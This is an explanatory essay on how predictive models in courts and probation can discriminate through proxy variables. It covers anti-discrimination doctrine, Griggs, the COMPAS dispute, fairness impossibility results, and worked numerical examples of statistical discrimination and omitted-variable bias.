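# Pattern-finding algorithms and the ban on discrimination: proxy variables in legal decision systems

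## What does the law forbid, and what does a predictive model do?

In statistics, to discriminate is to tell cases apart, while in law it is to treat people worse on a prohibited ground, such as race or sex. Courts, probation services and legal researchers use software that tells cases apart in order to score defendants by their risk of reoffending, predict how a judge will rule, or draft an answer from a case file. Such a model finds features that separate one group of past cases from another, and some of these features correlate closely with race, sex or religion. The dispute over such software is about when telling people apart becomes unlawful treatment.

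In its harmless sense, "discrimination" means sorting things by their differences, as a spam filter does. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a filter built from a million emails, 60% of which people had marked as spam. The program finds features that are associated with the spam label, such as certain words, spelling errors or the sender, and uses them to sort new messages. They call this neutral sorting "differentiation" and mostly keep "discrimination" for the objectionable kind, which Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, describes as "acting on personal differences that should not make a difference". Which differences those are depends partly on the setting. An employer may prefer an applicant for being better qualified but not for being white, although a film director may insist on a Black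 actor to play Martin Luther King.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids using as a ground for worse treatment. The list of these traits varies by statute. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, protects race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Title VI of the same Act covers any organisation that receives federal money, and protects only race, colour and national origin. In Europe, some provisions have a closed list and others leave it open.

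Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A landlord who turns a couple away on learning that they are Muslim discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. If a shop requires every employee to work on Saturdays, observant Jews cannot comply, and the rule is unlawful unless the shop has a good enough reason for it. The close American equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact, but disparate treatment usually requires intent or an explicit classification, while direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent.

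Direct discrimination is also generally harder to defend than indirect discrimination. Under EU law, according to von Ungern-Sternberg's *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, someone who applies a neutral rule can defend it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. For direct discrimination, the standard can be much stricter. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, has accepted unequal treatment of men and women only where it is compellingly required to solve problems that by their nature arise for only one sex. Some other grounds, such as age, allow wider exceptions, but any defence must pass a proportionality test.

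In American employment discrimination cases, the applicant and the employer take turns making their case. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, gives a simplified account of the steps. In a typical claim of direct discrimination, the applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected for a job that then stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and she must prove that the reason is a pretext. In a claim of indirect discrimination, she first shows that the employer selects one group at a markedly lower rate than another. The employer must then give a business justification, but she can still win by identifying another practice that would have served the employer's aims with less harm to the group.

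Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that anti-discrimination law applies in the same way whether a person makes the decision, an algorithm makes it, or a person accepts an algorithm's suggestion.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Indirect discrimination entered American law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly kept its Black workers in the Labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to start outside Labor.

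Neither requirement mentioned race, but the 1960 census found that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The Supreme Court left in place the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate, but still ruled for the workers. It held that Title VII also bars practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the employer has to show that a requirement bears a manifest relationship to the job. Duke Power could not show this, because it had adopted both requirements without studying whether they were related to performance, and white employees hired before the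 diploma rule had continued to work well and win promotion without a diploma. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

A high-school diploma is a typical input to a statistical model. The court rejected the diploma requirement in *Griggs* because it both excluded Black workers and had no demonstrated link to the work. If Duke Power had shown that graduates did the job better, it would have had a defence. Developers who fit a model to past outcomes already have evidence of that kind, since they selected the model for how well it predicts. In a claim of direct discrimination, however, a good prediction does not by itself excuse treating someone worse for being Black.

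*Griggs* applied to an employer, but criminal courts and probation services are part of the state, which is subject to a narrower constitutional rule. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect alone does not violate the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by government. The claimant must prove discriminatory intent. In 2001 the Court said that Title VI also prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal regulations had gone further and barred organisations that take federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its version of that rule effective 10 December 2025, and the Department of Education (2026) repealed its version in July 2026.

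In June 2026 the retreat reached employment, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. That standard is much less demanding than the one the Court applied to Duke Power in 1971. However, the opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims can still be brought, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The meaning of intent is also unsettled. In October 2026 the Court agreed to decide whether a group allegedly targeted by a race-neutral policy must show disproportionate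 harm to prove intent, as Balingit reported in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026).

### How a model learns from past cases

Most of these models come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcome of a new one. Suppose a court wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear if it releases them before trial. A clerk takes the files of ten people whom judges released last year and records three facts about each, along with whether the person appeared. The three facts are the features, and whether the person appeared is the label, the outcome the model has to predict. The cases here are invented.

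| Case | Missed an earlier court date | Has a job | Postcode | Label: missed the trial date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | West | no |
| 2 | no | yes | West | no |
| 3 | no | no | West | no |
| 4 | no | yes | West | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | West | no |
| 6 | yes | no | West | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | East | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | East | yes |
| 9 | yes | yes | East | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | East | no |

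The simplest useful model is a sum. Everyone starts from the same number, and each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called its weight. To fit the model, a program looks for the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. It counts a missed trial date as 1 and an appearance as 0, takes the difference between score and label in each case, squares it, and adds up the ten squares. The weights that make this total smallest are the fitted model. For the table above they give:

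score = 0.25 + 0.25 (if the defendant missed an earlier date) + 0 (if the defendant has no job) + 0.25 (if the defendant lives in East)

Half of the people with jobs missed their trial date, as did half of those without, so employment does not help predict who will miss trial and the model gives it no weight. The model gives postcode as much weight as a missed court date.

A new defendant lives in East and has never missed a trial date. Her score is 0.50, but it would be 0.25 if she lived in West. A score of 0.50 means the model predicts that about half of the people who share her features will miss a trial date. It carries no information about her beyond those features. None of the ten past cases combines an East address with a clean record, so the model calculates her score by adding the separate contributions of her address and her record. The court must still decide how to use the score.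 If it detains everyone who scores above 0.40, it will detain her, but it would have released her if she lived in West.

Real tools learn from thousands of cases and usually use more features and a more complicated formula, but the fitting follows the same logic. The people a court later scores may not be the people whose files supplied the examples.

### Three kinds of legal decision system

Risk scores are closest to the bail example. Their developers start from a table with one row per person and columns such as age and previous convictions. The label is usually rearrest or failure to appear. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal courts.

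Researchers train judgment predictors on the written facts of decided cases, turning the words into features and using the court's ruling as the label. Unlike rearrest, which happens to the defendant after release, a ruling is another person's decision, so a model that predicts rulings well will reproduce whatever habits produced them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the same problem in a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1980s to sift applicants. An employee had tuned it by hand to match the choices of earlier human selectors. To get the match, he gave negative weights to being female and to being non-white, and the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated unlawfully.

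Language models are the third kind. Their developers train them to predict the next word in a very large body of general text, then to follow instructions. A lawyer or judge gives such a model a case file and asks it for a ruling, a draft or advice. The model works from the text of the file instead of a table, and often produces no score. It can do this without being fitted to the court's own past cases. Nobody has picked the features, so a name, an address or a remark about someone's schooling goes in with the rest of the file.

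### Postcode as a proxy

The table of ten bail cases has no column for ethnicity. Suppose that most people in East belong to an ethnic minority and most people in West do not. The extra 0.25 for living in East then falls mainly on minority defendants, even though the program that fitted the weights had no information about their ethnicity. Postcode acts as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic. American banks produced a similar effect without software when they restricted mortgages in particular neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. The banks cited risk, and Black communities went without credit.

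A proxy can also be a combination of features that each seem neutral. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company discovering that 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. An employer who wanted to exclude dark-skinned people could reject everyone in that group without mentioning skin colour.

No such motive is needed for the bail model to use postcode. The smallest total of squared errors the program can reach is 2.00 with postcode in the table and about 2.06 without it. That small improvement is the only reason postcode has a weight, and if a column for ethnicity lowered the total further, the program would give ethnicity a weight too. The fitting procedure uses any difference that improves prediction, but the law forbids the use of some differences even when they do predict. Hinsch gives the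 example of employers who hesitate to promote women because they notice that more women than men of a certain age leave promising careers for family reasons. Even if the statistic is accurate, an ambitious woman who has never considered leaving has a complaint against an employer who acts on it.

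## Why does an accurate model treat groups differently?

The employer who hesitates to promote women may bear them no ill will. Economists use the term statistical discrimination for treating a person according to the average of her group because better information about her is missing or expensive. Hinsch points out that the concept exists to explain discrimination that need not involve contempt. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow worked out the theory in the early 1970s. In Phelps's model, a test measures ability imperfectly, so the employer can estimate ability better by adjusting each result towards the average of the applicant's group. Two applicants from different groups with the same result may then get different offers. Arrow showed that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people have less reason to acquire skills that employers will discount.

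A program that minimises prediction error does much the same as Phelps's employer. Suppose it has records of 2,000 released defendants, 1,000 in Group A and 1,000 in Group B, showing only each person's group and whether they reoffended. In Group A 500 people reoffended, and in Group B 200 did. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. If the program must give everyone the same score, the overall share, 0.35, produces the smallest total squared error, 455. If it can use group membership, it gives Group A 0.50 and Group B 0.20, and the total falls to 410. The program therefore keeps the separate scores, as it kept postcode in the bail example.

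Real tools also use other features. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the general rule that the score with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome among people with the same features. If previous convictions and age account for the whole difference in reoffending between Groups A and B, a column for group does not improve the score and gets no weight. The average score in Group A will still be higher, because the features associated with reoffending are more common there.

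In this sense statistical models discriminate by design, although their designers may not intend it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the EEOC, separates models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from those that are "too good". The first kind may have learned from examples distorted by managers' prejudice, or from records with too few members of a group, and better data can help. The second kind have found a real regularity, which exists because a useful trait is unevenly distributed in society, and more data will only confirm it. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that distance from home to work was one of its best predictors. It deliberately gave up some accuracy by dropping the feature, because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated.

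A person subject to a statistical prediction may object, in Hinsch's phrase, "Don't judge me by my group!" Taken literally, this objection applies to every statistical prediction, including a higher score for having missed a court date. Hinsch accepts that this kind of profiling is a universal habit of human thought and not wrong in itself, but he says an accurate profile can still be unfair, depending on the burdens it places on people. Wrong predictions are one such burden, and an accurate model can distribute them very unevenly.

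### Equal predictive value and unequal errors

Suppose now that the court has more features, and flags everyone above a certain score as high risk. Each person either reoffends or does not, and the flag is either right or wrong. Four quantities describe how well it works in a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
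- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the model failed to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the model flagged anyway.

If 60% of the people flagged in each group reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the flag misses 40% of the reoffenders in each group (an FNR of 0.4), the remaining figures can be worked out by counting.

| | Group A | Group B |
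|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

In Group A, the model correctly flags 60% of the 500 reoffenders, or 300 people. They make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the model flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The same calculation gives 80 wrong flags in Group B. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as high-risk in Group A as in Group B, even though 60% of the people flagged in each group do reoffend.

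The calculation works for any numbers. In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. An exception is a flag that is never wrong, which makes the middle term zero.

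A developer can choose which of the quantities to let differ, but each choice has a drawback. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the model could wrongly flag only 50 people and correctly flag only 75, so it would miss 425 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 200. Or it could keep the false negative rate at 40% in both groups and lower Group A's false positive rate to 10%, if the features allowed predictions that good. A flag would then be right 86% of the time in Group A and 60% of the time in Group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently by group.

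In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that scores expressing a probability can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition, calibration within groups, means that 30% of the people who score 0.3 in either group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two are balance conditions, which require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend do too.

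A few lines of algebra show why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For given x and y, the equation normally has only one solution for p, so the groups must have the same base rate. The equation holds for every p only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

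If base rates are equal, the program can easily meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score can't tell people apart. A program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Kleinberg and his co-authors also assumed that the scoring rule had no access to group membership and that, once the features were known, group membership added no information. The conflict therefore arises even when people with identical files get identical scores. It applies equally to judges who estimate risk without software.

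Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores rather than equal error rates. *Classification* illustrates this with a standard model that predicts income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Training included no fairness objective, yet the scores were close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people, and for men and women. According to *Classification*, this is expected when the features reveal group membership well enough, directly or through proxies. A developer who only tries to reduce error will therefore often get scores that mean the same thing in each group, with unequal error rates wherever the base rates differ.

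### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over these measures became public in May 2016, before either proof had appeared. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It began with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35 and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse burglary.

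ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters looked for a pattern beyond two cases by collecting the scores of all 18,610 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and some breaches of local ordinances. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

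| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

COMPAS does not use race as an input. Even so, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

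Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Among people with a medium or high score, roughly the same share of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend, so a judge could read the score the same way for both. Flores and colleagues found that the scores were also well calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed both ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply on the Broward data. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

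Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity shows roughly how much the base rates matter. If Black defendants had had the same base rate as white defendants, with their PPV and false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 45%. This doesn't explain why the base rates differ. Chouldechova also calculated that, at the predictive value observed for white defendants, Northpointe could have lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate only by missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

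Critics of ProPublica's analysis said that its cut-off of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at a much higher cut-off. A more serious mistake, discovered later, was that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but had kept those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall rate of reoffending at 36.2% after correction, down from 45.1%. The correction also changes the predictive values. It hardly changes the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

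Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap either. Among people who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The COMPAS questionnaire covers more than those four factors, so the remaining difference could come from its other questions.

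### Which measure matters?

ProPublica and Northpointe were answering different questions. Predictive value measures how often people with a given risk score go on to reoffend, which fits the view of a judge at a bail hearing, who knows the score but not the outcome. The false positive rate measures how often people who don't reoffend had been scored as high risk, which fits the view of someone who was detained but would have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the principle of treating like cases alike supports either measure, depending on whether "alike" means having the same score or later behaving the same way.

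According to the same entry, Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be stronger evidence against members of one group than against members of another. Hu replies that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. Babic and Johnson King instead compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and treat a difference as a sign, though not proof, that the people responsible care less about one group than another.

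Discrimination law may not require any of these measures. Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that the law is a side constraint, meaning that it rules out certain ways of reaching a decision and otherwise leaves people free to pursue their own aims, rather than giving a program a quantity called fairness to maximise. This describes the constitutional rule in *Washington v. Davis* well, since an unequal effect alone does not break that rule. It fits *Griggs* less well, because there the unequal effect obliged Duke Power to justify its tests.

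The effect of the error rates also depends on how a court uses the score. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives people with a high score the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap between the longest and shortest sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if a high score added twelve months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score instead brought help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same errors would give that help more often to Black defendants who did not need it than to white defendants who did not need it.

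Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between the usual fairness measures looks inescapable because they judge a decision procedure in isolation, apart from the inequalities that produced the base rates and the harm that follows a bad score. Reducing that harm does not equalize the error rates or overturn the impossibility theorem, but it makes the unequal rates less harmful to the people affected.

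### Rearrest and reoffending

So far the label has been treated as the truth about each person, but in the Broward data "reoffended" means that the police arrested someone again and booked them into jail. Chouldechova notes that, according to FBI figures for 2015, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people counted as law-abiding in the data therefore probably committed offences that nobody traced to them. If the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the gap between the recorded base rates will be larger or smaller than the gap between the real ones.

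Suppose that 400 out of every 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, but the police arrest 300 of them in one group and only 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A program with no other information will give the first group higher scores. These scores will be accurate for arrests, but the true base rates are equal, so the difference in scores has no basis as a prediction of reoffending. For the same reason, the impossibility results would not apply to reoffending here. The Broward records contain arrests but not undetected crimes, so they cannot show how much of the gap between 51% and 39% arises this way.

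Somebody also has to decide which arrests count as reoffending. ProPublica followed Northpointe's definition, which covers any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so an arrest for driving with an expired licence could make someone a reoffender. A judge worried about public safety might prefer to predict violent crime, which is closer to the harm the judge wants to prevent. But violent crimes are rarer, and COMPAS's predictions of them were much worse. Only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime were arrested for one in the next two years.

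The same choice arises outside criminal justice. Barocas and Selbst point out that an employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first turn "good" into something measurable, and that reasonable people will disagree about how. Some definitions may exclude more members of a protected group than others, and the definition is chosen before the program starts minimising error. Barocas and Selbst conclude that designers have to consider the likely effect on those groups when they choose the label.

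### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy in general, although many researchers and companies describe one. He quotes versions of the trade-off claim from Google, from the American defence research agency DARPA and from work in computer science, management, psychology and law. Accuracy is always measured against a chosen label, which only stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. When the label is biased, a correction that makes a model less accurate about the label can improve its predictions of what the label stands in for.

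The policing example supports his argument. Giving both groups the same score would increase the error in predicting arrests and reduce the error in predicting offences. Cofone also relies on research showing that several models can predict a label about equally well while differing in how they treat groups. When such models exist, a developer can reduce a disparity with little or no loss of accuracy. Chouldechova found similar flexibility in the COMPAS data. When she allowed the predictive values for Black and white defendants to differ slightly, the range of error rates compatible with the identity became quite large, although a real model still has to be good enough to achieve them.

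Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that measures such as equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and true positive rates in each group, already contain accuracy and so cannot conflict with it. But a model can equalise its error rates by becoming worse for one group. According to *Classification*, when base rates differ, forcing equal error rates on predictors that were already as good as the data allowed generally makes them perform worse in some groups than they could. In the example of Groups A and B, lowering Group A's false positive rate to 10% at the same predictive value raised the number of wrong predictions in that group from 400 to 475.

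Cofone's argument is therefore strongest against people who treat the label as beyond question. If the label is sound and the base rates really differ, the impossibility results still hold, and some corrections will reduce accuracy. He acknowledges this and proposes a test for identifying when a trade-off may occur. Corrections to a tool trained on arrests are difficult to check because nobody has a full record of offences. A court that wants to adjust the scores for uneven policing needs evidence from outside the arrest data to estimate how uneven the policing is.

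## How does a protected characteristic affect a decision when it is not in the data?

COMPAS produced unequal error rates without using race as an input. Deleting the race column before training, which researchers call blindness, leaves in the data any information that the other columns contain about race. It does guarantee that the model never receives that column, whereas nobody can guarantee that a loan officer who has met an applicant is unaware of the applicant's race. American credit rules require something like blindness, since they forbid lenders to consider race in any system for evaluating applicants.

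### Rebuilding a deleted characteristic

Suppose a file contains many small facts about each person, such as their brand of phone or favourite shop. Each fact is true of 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B, and the groups are equal in size. If a program looks at only one fact and guesses A whenever it is true, it is right only 60% of the time. It does much better if it counts the facts and guesses A when more than half of them are true.

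| Number of facts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

These figures assume that the facts are independent within each group. Real features overlap, since someone's bus route and local shops both depend on their address, so each extra feature adds less than it does in the table. If group membership would help to predict the label, the weights that predict the label best will tend to combine the same facts that indicate membership, even if nobody asks the program to guess anyone's group.

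A developer who checks features one at a time can miss a proxy that combines two of them. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls. Once the school has many female graduates, attendance alone is a weak guide to sex, and so is age alone. But everyone who attended and is above a certain age is male.

A feature that reveals little about a protected characteristic overall can still reveal it almost perfectly for some people. Weerts and colleagues measured how much each column in the Adult dataset, a standard test set of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, reveals about sex on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the columns are interchangeable). The column for a person's relationship to the householder scored highest, at only 0.271. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands in the data were male, and 2,328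 of the 2,331 wives were female. Deleting the sex column therefore does almost nothing to hide the sex of the 45% of people recorded as husbands or wives.

### A test on mortgage data

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) tested the effect of deleting inputs from a loan-pricing model. They built a simulation from mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990, which record each applicant's race. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated clients with about 50 variables each, and used it to predict default for 2,000 new clients. One version of the model included race as an input, a second left it out, and a third left out both race and the ten variables most strongly correlated with it.

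With race included, the predicted default rates differed between white, Black and Hispanic clients. Much of the difference remained when Gillis and Spiess removed race. When they removed the other ten variables too, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

Gillis and Spiess had to simulate the defaults because the Boston records show only what happened to each application, and they warn against reading their figures as facts about real lending. They also assumed that race had no effect on default beyond the other variables. The remaining gap could therefore exist without the forest having reconstructed race, because features such as education can predict default in their own right and still be unevenly distributed between groups. The simulation is good evidence that a gap can remain after race is deleted, but weaker evidence about why. Gillis and Spiess also cite work by Fuster and colleagues,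 who used data on real mortgage performance and likewise found that excluding race had a limited effect.

Deleting a protected characteristic from the data can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis and Spiess discuss credit scores that give too little credit for loans from outside mainstream banks, which minority borrowers may use more. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black borrowers have the same low score, and that 30 of the white borrowers and 10 of the Black borrowers default. A model given only the score will charge all of them for a 20% risk. If it were also given their race, it could account for the lower default rate among Black borrowers and charge them for a 10% risk.

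### The omitted-variable formula

In the bail example, postcode received a weight of 0.25 although nobody had shown that living in East makes people miss court. A feature can gain weight because of something missing from the data. Economists call the result omitted-variable bias. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) cites work by Pope and Sydnor that analyses proxies this way.

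Suppose that the outcome really depends on two things:

Y = a + bX + cU + error

Here Y is the outcome, X is a feature in the data, and U is a variable that affects the outcome but is not in the data. The error is everything else that affects Y, and it is not correlated with X or U. A program that has only X will fit the model Y = constant + wX, and the question is what the value of the weight w will be.

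The covariance of two quantities, written Cov, measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of X, written Var(X), is its covariance with itself. With the best weight, the model's remaining errors have no covariance with X, because if they still rose or fell with X, a different weight would make them smaller. So Cov(X, Y − wX) = 0, which rearranges to w = Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). Replacing Y with the true relationship gives:

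Cov(X,Y) = b × Var(X) + c × Cov(X,U)

The constant a drops out because it never varies, and the error drops out because it has no correlation with X. Dividing by Var(X) gives the weight:

w = b + c × Cov(X,U)/Var(X)

Here b is the effect of X itself, and c is the effect of the unmeasured variable, U. The fraction is the average difference in U between people whose X differs by one unit. If X is living in the North rather than the South, and U is something a person either has or does not have, the fraction is the share of northerners who have it minus the share of southerners who do.

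The extra term disappears only if U does not affect the outcome or has no correlation with X. It does not depend on the number of cases, so collecting more would only make the estimate of the same weight more precise. The term can also be negative, in which case it hides some of X's effect. The weight w is the best one available for predicting the outcome from X alone, but it is wrong as a measure of X's effect on the outcome.

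### An unmeasured hardship

Suppose a court scores 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B for their risk of missing a trial date. Most people have a 10% risk. People with a certain hardship, such as a job with unpredictable shifts, have a 40% risk, but the court does not record who has this hardship. It affects 60% of Group A and 20% of Group B.

Postcode has no effect of its own on the risk, so within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to have the hardship. However, 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in the North, and everyone else lives in the South.

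| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People from Group A | 800 | 200 |
| People from Group B | 200 | 800 |
| Group A, with the hardship | 480 | 120 |
| Group B, with the hardship | 40 | 160 |
| Share with the hardship | 52% | 28% |
| Average risk | 25.6% | 18.4% |

A model that has only postcode will score every northerner 25.6% and every southerner 18.4%, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap. Postcode has no effect of its own, so b is zero. The hardship adds 30 percentage points to the risk, so c is 0.30. The fraction is 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24. The weight for living in the North is therefore 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.072, or 7.2 points.

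A northerner without the hardship has a true risk of 10% but scores 25.6%. If the court detains everyone who scores above 20%, it will detain all the northerners and none of the southerners. Among people without the hardship, who all have the same true risk, it will detain 80% of those in Group A and 20% of those in Group B.

Now suppose the developer adds group membership to the data. Within each group, postcode does not help predict who has the hardship, so its weight falls to zero. The model instead scores everyone in Group A 28% and everyone in Group B 16%, which is open use of a protected characteristic. The gap between the groups' average scores is now 12 points. With postcode alone, the averages were 24.2% and 19.8%, so deleting group membership had reduced the gap to about 4 points but made what remained harder to see.

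If the court records the hardship, both effects disappear. People with it score 40% and people without it score 10%, wherever they live and whichever group they belong to. The average scores are still 28% for Group A and 16% for Group B, because the hardship is more common in Group A.

### Why does the proxy predict?

Postcode is useful in this example because group membership is linked to both postcode and hardship. A feature can also correlate with the outcome for other reasons, and some writers think the reason matters. Prince and Schwarcz, for example, use the term "proxy discrimination" only when a neutral practice is useful at least partly because of its unequal effect on a protected group. The arrows in this table mean "influences".

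| Why the feature predicts | Causal pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The protected characteristic causes the outcome | Characteristic → outcome; characteristic → feature | A gene causes an illness, and carriers visit a support group's website |
| The characteristic works through an unmeasured variable | Characteristic → unmeasured variable → outcome; characteristic → feature | Young women drive more carefully on average than young men, and an insurer without data on care uses a feature linked to sex |
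| The feature predicts for a separate reason | Other cause → outcome; other cause → feature; the characteristic merely correlates with the other cause | Education affects an applicant's qualifications and vocabulary, and is also linked to religious belief |

The gene for Huntington's disease is the clearest case of direct causation, since almost everyone with the harmful version eventually develops the disease. If the law forbids an insurer to use genetic tests, its program can partly replace them with data on visits to a Huntington's website. The gene would remain a useful predictor whatever other data the program had, so a program without the test result will always gain from features that reveal who has the harmful version.

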